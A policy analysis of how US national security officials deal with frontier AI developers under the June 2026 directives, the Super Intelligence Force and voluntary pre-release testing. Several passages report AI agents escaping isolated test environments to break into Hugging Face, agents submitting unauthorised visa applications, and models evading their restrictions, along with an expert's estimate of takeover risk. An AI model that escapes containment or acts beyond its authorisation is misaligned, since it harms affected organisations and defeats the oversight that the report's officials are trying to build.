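# How the Priorities, Legal Limits and Incentives of US National Security Officials Shape AI Policy

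## Which officials deal with frontier AI developers, and under what authority

US national security policy on artificial intelligence (AI) covers how the federal government buys, tests, protects and restricts the most capable AI models. A handful of companies train those models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, so much of the policy concerns how the government deals with these frontier developers. Many offices deal with them at the same time. The Defense Department (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys models for military use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, assesses how well models can hack. The Commerce Department controls exports. Other officials pass on warnings about spies and software flaws. The Pentagon and Anthropic are on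 opposite sides of a lawsuit.

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to seek approval before releasing a new model. Officials who want something from a developer therefore buy it, ask for it, or use a power that Congress granted for other purposes. Their options depend on their position in government and the kind of legal instrument they rely on.

### Statutes, orders, contracts and requests

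Only a statute passed by Congress, or a regulation that an agency issues under one, can place a new general duty on private companies and punish those that ignore it. Protection from liability also requires a statute. Businesses that share data on cyber threats, for example, rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise violate wiretapping or surveillance rules. That law was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, and no president can extend it by order.

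An executive order is a written instruction from the president that executive branch officials must follow. It binds companies only if a statute already gives those officials power over them. For example, Trump set up voluntary government access to certain models before release through Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Under its standard closing provisions, agencies must act within existing law and available funds, and nobody outside the government gains a right to sue over the order.

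A presidential memorandum has much the same legal force, although less of it may be public. The White House published the text of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, but Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days. The memorandum applies to the "national security enterprise": the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Trump wants them to adopt commercial AI faster. The memorandum affects developers mainly through their contracts, because agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies.

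An agency can write terms into a contract that no statute requires, but they bind a developer only if the developer agrees to them. The agency's leverage therefore depends on how much the developer wants the business and how badly the agency needs the product.

Officials also make informal requests. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. In MeriTalk's account, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton cited no legal power for this instruction and offered the incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. Developers still have reason to comply with such requests, because the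 government is also a large customer, an export licensing authority and a prosecutor.

A president cannot order developers to submit their models without authority from the Constitution or a statute. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three because no statute authorised the seizure and his powers as commander in chief did not extend to it. Lawyers still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Under that test, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when the action defies Congress's expressed will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

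An administration that wants to compel a developer must therefore find a statute that allows it to. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety tests. Critics doubted that the Act gave him this power, and Trump rescinded the order before any court had ruled on the question. Trump claimed no comparable power in Executive Order 14409.

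### The main offices

The table below lists the main bodies, what each wants from frontier developers, and what each can force them to do. Many entries draw on the two June 2026 directives and on the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

| Body | What it wants from developers | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
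| White House staff, including the National Cyber Director | An American lead in AI; early word of breaches and hacks; a common line across agencies | Nothing directly. Staff work through the president and through agencies that hold statutory powers |
| The Pentagon | The newest models, from several vendors and without delay; no vendor able to switch off or alter a model in use | Performance of signed contracts. It can also cancel contracts and, under separate statutes, exclude a supplier |
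| NSA, an agency within the Pentagon | Early access to models with strong hacking skills; cooperation against theft of models | No access before release under Executive Order 14409, since developers volunteer. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| Director of National Intelligence | Advanced models for the intelligence agencies; prompt reports of incidents | Contract terms within the intelligence agencies; no regulatory power over developers |
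| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Defensive tools for civilian agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities | Its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, not to developers |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in Commerce | Access to major models for testing, before and after release | Nothing. It tests by agreement |
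| Bureau of Industry and Security, in Commerce | Control over which foreign users obtain sensitive technology | Export licences, backed by civil and criminal penalties under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Energy Department | Models for its laboratories; partners in scientific and nuclear security work | Performance of contracts, and control of nuclear secrets; no say over ordinary releases |
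| Treasury | Help in finding and patching software flaws that threaten banks and other essential services | Nothing through the clearinghouse it leads, which companies join voluntarily |
| Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Compliance with existing criminal, fraud and consumer protection law | Investigations and lawsuits; the Justice Department can also prosecute |
| Congressional committees | Testimony, documents and explanations of incidents | Subpoenas for witnesses and records. New duties need a statute from the whole Congress |

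CAISI and the NSA test models and know the most about what they can do, but they have the least power to stop them and cannot require developers to hand one over before release. The Bureau of Industry and Security can forbid a transaction only if it involves an export, and the Justice Department generally gets involved after something has gone wrong. An official worried about a new model therefore has to persuade the developer, or persuade another agency that its statute applies. In one such case, the administration had by July 2026 required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how that episode might affect companies' willingness to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

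CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement agency. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer. They also did not provide for publishing test results. In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the lead on testing to Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and left Commerce, acting through NIST, in a consulting role.

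Treasury oversees the financial system, and banks run on software in which advanced models can now find flaws at scale. Trump told it to form a clearinghouse where developers and operators of essential services work together to find these flaws and distribute patches. The White House announced the group's launch in mid-July, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget, so the clearinghouse's capacity was uncertain from the start.

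The Energy Department deals with developers mostly as a scientific partner. It runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and leads the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to apply AI to research. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright and White House science officials met representatives of 24 technology companies in December 2025. After the meeting, OpenAI pointed to its earlier work deploying models on the supercomputers of the nuclear security laboratories, according to Nextgov's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025). NSPM-11 extends the mission to national security work.

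Congress controls budgets as well as statutes, and its committees can question officials and executives in public. For example, the House Science Committee (2026) scheduled a hearing on the administration's AI plans for January 14. The majority party controls most subpoenas, so elections matter to developers. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and the new majorities take their seats in January 2027. Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*, a commentary hostile to Trump, gave an early tally of at least 54 Democratic seats in the Senate and 252 in the House, with some races still open. Engadget expected the new majorities to investigate technology companies' dealings with the administration (*DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

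### From Executive Order 14110 to the directives of June 2026

Biden promoted the use of AI alongside government oversight of its risks. Executive Order 14110 covered the whole economy. National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, pressed military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI, barred certain uses and made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers' voluntary tests. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later, in Executive Order 14179, told officials to end the measures that had grown out of it. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance, chiefly with China, and called for removing regulatory barriers, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The plan still provided for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, led by CAISI. NSM-25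 stayed in force until June 2026.

By then the administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its Claude models, and Anthropic had disclosed that another model, Claude Mythos, was highly proficient at finding flaws in existing code. Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11 followed within three days of each other. Observers disagree about their direction. Klare compares the directives with Trump's own position in 2025 and sees a more cautious, custodial stance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares NSPM-11 with its predecessor, NSM-25, and describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The Congressional Research Service finds more continuity than either. In its view, the government still relied on voluntary evaluations and existing powers but shifted its attention from AI safety, such as whether models act in line with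 human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. This account seems to best describe what developers faced, because neither directive created a new legal duty to submit a model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. He named it the Super Intelligence Force, using the term for AI that he had told the executive branch to adopt the week before. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

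Clayton had been a Wall Street lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan before the Senate confirmed him as intelligence chief in July 2026, and he had no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). His models for AI governance reflect that career, as he has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. So is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.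 None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses both CAISI and the export control bureau.

The task force has no statutory authority, and its leaders bring the powers of their own agencies (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton told CNBC that enforcement against wrongdoing would go through the FTC or the Justice Department (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). The Justice Department has since formed a separate task force, announced on November 5. Under an October 13 memorandum, that task force coordinates the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group (Bracewell 2026, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

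When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the White House had not released details of the group's powers. The first public account of its charter came from the Wall Street Journal and Politico, which had each seen a copy. The charter covers threats to financial services, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, along with biological risks. Members are to review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", as Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* puts it. The charter also provides for recommendations on legislation, and the group may consider legally requiring developers to report breaches, hacks and successful attempts to bypass a model's safety restrictions, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of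 Super Intelligence Force in US*.

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. Members adopted the charter and commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. Michael took charge of a committee on incident reporting and response, Kupor of one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson of one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that AI chief executives signed in September. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is therefore designing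 the system through which developers would report their failures, while his department is both a customer for their models and a party to the dispute with Anthropic.

The leaders also warned developers that week that they would not put up with late incident reports, weak repairs or "a failure to take responsibility". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Clayton said the group was considering mandatory reporting. The group could recommend such a rule, but imposing a general duty to report would take Congress or an agency that already has the authority by statute.

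Relations with Congress began badly. Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had received no notice of the plan. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, was more hopeful. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he wrote that the case for the group was clear and that self-regulation could work if companies cooperated with the government and other stakeholders.

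The charter gives the task force 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. Counting from Trump's announcement, the deadline is February 1, 2027. Gold counts from the adoption of the charter, which would make it about February 12. No public version of the report had appeared by early December 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Michael promised on November 4 that a separate guide to all the laws and regulations that already apply to AI developers would come "in the next week or two". CNA's account of the group's November 12 meeting does not mention the guide. Neither does CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which covers a December 3 meeting that set dates for companies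 to carry out parts of the accord. Explaining the purpose of the effort, Michael had said that without a framework that gives the public confidence in the companies, the likely result was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry". Either deadline for the report falls after the new Congress has taken its seats.

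## What national security officials want from AI, and which dangers they rank first

National security officials want American companies to build the best AI models before anyone else does. They also want their agencies to get those models quickly and on dependable terms, and they want to keep foreign governments from stealing them. NSPM-11 is the fullest public statement of these aims. Officials rarely compare dangers in public, so it is harder to tell which ones worry them most. The best indications come from threat assessments, testimony, and the deadlines and penalties in the June 2026 directives.

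### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump signed the memorandum on June 5, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), though some secondary accounts, including Klare's, give June 6. The policy's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. They bind agencies rather than companies, but Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that agencies will turn them into contract requirements.

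Adoption means getting new models to military and intelligence staff sooner. Under the text published by the White House, agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to those staff "without delay". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures. The changes were meant to let them quickly adopt models from several vendors and to close the gap between what the public and government staff can use. Small Wars Journal interprets this as a tacit admission that classification and procurement rules had left the military behind commercial users. Developers that want the business will probably have to prepare a government version at about the time of their commercial release. Some agency heads were already pushing for faster adoption, including CIA Director John Ratcliffe, who set out his plans in a speech covered by the Washington Examiner's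 *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (2026).

Adaptation means changing a commercial or open-source model to suit an agency's own purposes. Agencies are to use large and small suppliers and, where possible, share their customised tools with one another. If no commercial product meets their security or mission needs, they may build their own. Developers therefore face requests to let agencies modify a model and share the result, as well as competition from open-source models, which agencies can often modify without negotiating with a vendor.

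Assurance has the largest consequences for developers. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each term:

- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
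- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action.

Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

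The definitions leave open who does the steering and correcting. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, takes "steerable" to mean responsive to the commander's intent in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary he wrote with Horowitz. The developer of an ordinary commercial model can often correct a fault on its own by updating or withdrawing the model. The assurance pillar would restrict both steps for a model in military use, even if the developer had found a dangerous fault. Officials want this restriction because they depend on a few companies. Nguyen writes that the government is a major customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

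Accountability places the fewest direct demands on developers. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance, so developers have no formal role in judging whether a particular use is acceptable. Small Wars Journal counts these prohibitions among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US policy document on AI, but notes that the memorandum provides no dedicated oversight body or reporting requirement to enforce them.

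### What changed from NSM-25

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented NSM-25 as the country's first strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" (Sullivan (2024), *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). His case for it also began with strategic competition, so that emphasis predates Trump's NSPM-11. The largest difference between the two memoranda is the framework published alongside NSM-25. It prohibited certain uses of AI, identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. The privacy group EPIC objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticises the new memorandum for referring to the privacy of "American citizens", when constitutional protections also extend to noncitizens.

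Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military technologies, sees "more continuity than change". He notes that experts from both parties have long wanted a human chain of command to be accountable for military AI, and that NSM-25 reflected the same view. He is unsure whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Nguyen sees a change in who tests the models. Under Biden, voluntary tests of frontier models went through NIST, a civilian body, while NSPM-11 has the national security agencies build their own testing methods and makes assurance a contract term.

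The two memoranda have similar aims, but the older framework gave officials much more detailed instructions, including which uses were prohibited and which checks had to come first. NSPM-11 instead gave the responsible bodies 90 days, until September 3, to write a new governance policy for national security systems. EPIC's criticism therefore applies to the memorandum itself, and a strict policy could answer much of it. The change also removed a list of government prohibitions that developers could cite when negotiating over a sensitive use, although that list had not prevented a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon while NSM-25 was still in force.

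### When being first reduces risk

When Trump appointed him to lead the Super Intelligence Force, Clayton gave the administration's main reason for moving quickly on AI. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal (*Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*, The Korea Times, 2026). He argued that coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would leave the government better able to deal with them. About two weeks later, he told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical capability (Frudd, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*, 2026).

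The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that rival governments will develop powerful AI whatever the United States does. The second is that the country with the strongest models will be the first to learn what they can do in attack and defence. The third is that American officials and companies will use that knowledge to protect the public before a rival can catch up.

The first assumption has some support. Klare reports that Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, has written that Beijing may be closer to its own version of Claude Mythos than many American policymakers hope. The third assumption is less secure, because a lead reduces the risk only for those who act on it in time. In cyber defence, for example, if an American model finds a flaw in hospital software before a Chinese model can, the software company has time to write a patch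 and hospitals have time to install it. But if the American lead is six months and many hospitals take nine months to install the patch, those hospitals will still be exposed when the Chinese model arrives.

Leading in AI can also add to a danger. American companies sell access to their models, so a foreign government may be able to use American AI without building its own. According to Frudd, an Anthropic report found that the Iranian regime had used the company's models to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East. More capable American models would not by themselves have prevented this, and might have been more useful to Iran.

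The leading companies also have the most to steal. In October, prosecutors announced the arrest of an OpenAI software engineer, a Saudi national, on allegations that he had hidden a recording device in an office used for highly confidential meetings. Clayton said the case showed why winning the race was a national security matter. The case is at least as good a reason for tighter security at the leading companies, because a successful thief could give a rival much of the benefit of American research at little cost.

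Accidents are another risk of being first. The developer of the most advanced system may be the first to encounter a new kind of failure, and a company in a hurry has less time to look for one. The danger would remain if the United States came second, because a Chinese system could also fail and American officials might understand it less well. A large lead could make caution easier, because the country ahead could delay a release for more testing and still keep its position. Trump has argued against slowing down, saying it could give Chinese companies an advantage, according to The Korea Times.

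Clayton's argument is therefore strongest for threats from adversaries' own AI. It is much weaker for the misuse, theft or failure of American models, because those risks depend more on access controls, security and testing than on who is ahead.

### Threat assessments as evidence of priorities

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes an Annual Threat Assessment on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. The 2026 edition, released on March 18, has three broad categories: homeland threats, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors" (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). AI is listed under technological challenges, together with quantum computing.

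Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented the findings to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Her remarks, published as Gabbard (2026), *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, began with migration, drug cartels, Islamist terrorism and missiles, then covered cyberattacks and the Arctic before discussing AI separately. Gabbard said that this order followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. It therefore reflects political choices as well as the analysts' judgement, and does not mean that the agencies consider the Arctic more dangerous than AI.

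Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was far more prominent in the intelligence agencies' 2026 annual threat assessment than in the previous two. In 2024, the agencies discussed AI's possible role in developing chemical weapons, along with fake content and mass surveillance by authoritarian governments. In 2025, they concentrated on Russia's battlefield use of AI and on China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030. In 2026, they described AI as a force that shapes many other threats, including those from China, Russia and terrorist groups, which makes it difficult to give AI a single place in a ranking. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a structural shift towards treating AI, quantum computing and advanced semiconductors as the main components of national power.

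A danger can also disappear from the assessment without becoming less serious. Officials talked at length in 2024 about AI in election interference and disinformation, but Defense One found no meaningful mention of either in the 2026 report or hearing. Over those two years, AI-generated disinformation had continued to spread, and the Republican Party and the Trump administration had dismantled programmes against misinformation. Even a generally favourable review in The National Interest (2026) criticised the agencies for hedging on specific cyber operations already under way and on the most likely Taiwan crisis, though it gave the cyber analysis a strong grade.

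Staff cuts may weaken this evidence further. Gabbard's office said that it had cut its workforce by nearly 30 per cent, according to MeriTalk. She also abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which studied long-term changes in technology and other fields. Senators raised the matter in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), calling the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, "depleted" in one question. Clayton promised to review the council but did not commit to restoring the futures group. With fewer people studying long-term questions, the agencies may pay less attention to AI dangers that have no precedent.

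Threat assessments also do not record how individual officials would trade one danger against another. A confidential survey could do that, if enough serving officials took part. In tabletop exercises, such as the "Day After" series run by the research organisation RAND, participants respond to an invented crisis. These exercises can show how people reason under pressure and where plans fail. They are less useful for ranking dangers, because the designers choose the crisis in advance and participants may have more time, or less at stake, than officials in a real one. The ranking below is therefore an inference from what officials have said and done in public, not an official list.

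### How officials appear to rank the dangers

Officials often describe several dangers as serious, so their actions are a better guide to how they rank them, especially when they set deadlines, attach penalties or create new bodies. By that measure, falling behind China comes first, followed by losing access to an AI tool in wartime and then cyberattack. Model theft, AI systems acting outside their instructions, and biological and chemical weapons rank lower, but the evidence for the order of these three is thin.

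Officials raise the danger of **falling behind China** in almost every statement. The intelligence agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI, and Defense One quotes their finding that it is driving adoption "at scale" with its large talent pool, extensive data and government money. Clayton said at his confirmation hearing that intelligence assessments must take more account of economic and technological competition, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus*. Under NSPM-11, the intelligence agencies must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness.

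The concern extends beyond the models to the computing power they run on. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Clayton that countries with ample computing power would have tangible advantages on the battlefield. He asked whether China and other adversaries were trying to turn Americans against new data centres. Clayton replied that, as a nominee, he knew of no intelligence on the subject, but he agreed to monitor foreign propaganda if confirmed. The exchange, recorded by the committee, shows how a local dispute over where to build a data centre can become a national security question.

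**Losing access in wartime.** Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that the military needs a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". He threatened to terminate contracts to enforce this, a stronger measure than he applied to most other dangers. Gabbard had not mentioned this risk in her March statement. It seems to have become prominent because of the dispute with Anthropic, which Klare, Nguyen and Horowitz all identify as background to the memorandum. Buying from several vendors offers some protection, but cutting off a vendor for its conduct is riskier because it can cause the loss that officials fear. Horowitz asks how the country would benefit from giving up the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

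**Cyberattack.** Officials can point to more recorded incidents of cyberattack than of most other dangers. Gabbard named China and Russia as the most persistent and active threats, and said that North Korea had probably stolen $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. She said AI was likely to accelerate such threats, although defenders would use it too. Her example was an August 2025 extortion campaign against government, health and emergency services, in which the attackers used an AI tool. Defense One attributes the operation to China, but the published transcript refers only to "cyber actors", so the case is weak evidence of Chinese government involvement.

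Cyberattack is the first priority in testing new models. Executive Order 14409 defines covered frontier models by their cyber capability alone, so a model that was weak at hacking but dangerous in some other way would not be covered.

**Theft of models.** NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. The agencies can offer threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint attack exercises and better security for data centres. One threat the partnerships are meant to counter is malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Officials rank theft below the first three dangers in that they have offered companies help without requiring them to accept it. The separate ranking is somewhat artificial, because officials also treat theft as part of the competition with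 China. In his written answers to senators, Clayton committed to ensuring that adversaries cannot use advanced AI to undermine American security.

Officials had mentioned the danger of AI systems acting outside their instructions before the incidents of summer 2026 became public. Gabbard told senators in March that humans must remain in control of how AI is used, and of machines that might autonomously violate the interests of Americans. NSPM-11 calls for research into steerability and controllability. Her statement and NSPM-11 are mainly about building dependable equipment and keeping people in charge of it, and neither describes a system that resists correction or tries to escape.

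At least one government expert, Paul Christiano, is far more worried. He was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects precautions to lower the risk but still considers it exceptionally high. One adviser's opinion doesn't show what CAISI's staff believe, but it does show that the public documents may not capture the full range of views among the government's experts.

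**Biological and chemical weapons.** In March, Gabbard mentioned these weapons only briefly, once on the growing threat from advancing capabilities and once on North Korea's arsenal, and did not connect them with AI. NSPM-11's public text does not mention them. Clayton would not commit to restoring the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center when Senator Kirsten Gillibrand urged him to, according to MeriTalk. The Super Intelligence Force has since included biological risks in its charter and in the study it commissioned, which suggests that officials now give the subject higher priority. Their saying little in public is only weak evidence of indifference, because they have good reason to classify details of weapons threats, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex.

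### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,000 agents exploited a software vulnerability to escape environments meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some then shared information and took on different roles, according to NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). More incidents came to light in the following months, including the visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted.

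These events made an abstract danger much easier for politicians to discuss. The Korea Times reported that voters who feared AI would displace workers were already pressing lawmakers to slow its development, and that the incidents strengthened those concerns. Cybernews reported that several Democratic and Republican lawmakers were also alarmed by researchers' warnings that people building AI believe it could kill humans within a decade. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, were due to appear at the same Washington event to urge Congress to act faster. The administration's concern began earlier. Klare lists evidence of models evading their restrictions among the developments that made officials rethink their approach before June.

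The clearest change among officials was that they paid more attention to incident reporting. In March, Gabbard had spoken in general terms about keeping humans in control. By October, the Super Intelligence Force had a committee on the subject and was considering mandatory reports. A developer whose agents entered an outside system could now expect senior officials to ask when it found out, whom it told and how it fixed the problem.

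The main policy did not change. Trump continued to resist tighter rules and argued that federal law enforcement could deal with bad actors who misuse AI. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force concentrated on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. This approach suits a criminal who uses a model to steal data, but it is harder to apply to agents that break into a system without anyone telling them to, because prosecutors in hacking cases generally have to prove a person's intent.

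Officials also continued to put the race with China first. Clayton stressed American leadership and foreign espionage in his October interviews. According to NPR, David Sacks, the president's adviser, answered calls for a coordinated slowdown by saying that companies worried about their unreleased models didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that one company slowing down alone would not relieve the pressure on the others. He agrees with officials that the United States should keep its lead over China, but he sees the incidents as "warning shots" that leave limited time to act.

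Christiano sees the Hugging Face break-in as a much closer warning. He thinks the agents acted almost as they would in an attempted AI takeover. The main differences were that they did not treat humans as obstacles and did not seek full control. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, while security and oversight improve. Clayton's group has so far treated the incidents as failures of security and reporting, to be remedied by faster disclosure and better repairs.

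## Testing models before release when participation is voluntary

Testing a model before its release could warn officials earlier than incident reports, which reach them only after something has gone wrong. No statute entitles officials to do this testing, so they rely on developers' consent. The NSA and other agencies review models with strong hacking capabilities under section 3 of Executive Order 14409. CAISI tests models for a wider set of national security risks under separate agreements, some of which predate the order.

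### The steps in section 3

Trump gave three officials 60 days to set up the scheme: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the director of the NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST.

Their first task was to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that puts models on a common scale of cyber capability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The text in the Federal Register then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, after consultation with other officials. The phrase could mean that the director sets the threshold, or only that the director decides which models pass it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu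 assumes that the director does both. She objects that no outside expert could then catch a mistake. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. She concedes that an extra assessor would add time and cost.

The developer starts the process by asking whether a model it is still building is covered. It may have to guess the answer beforehand. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the criteria are secret and did not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to assess their own models first and to have staff with security clearances ready.

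If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The terms are supposed to protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks by government staff. The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though many news accounts count them back from public release. A covered model would therefore go to the government first, then to the partners and finally to the public. Trump set no length for the partner stage.

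The developer and the government choose the partners together. The aim is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. Anthropic had already tried this with Claude Mythos, which it gave to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to R&D World (2026), the model flagged more than 10,000 previously unknown serious flaws, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

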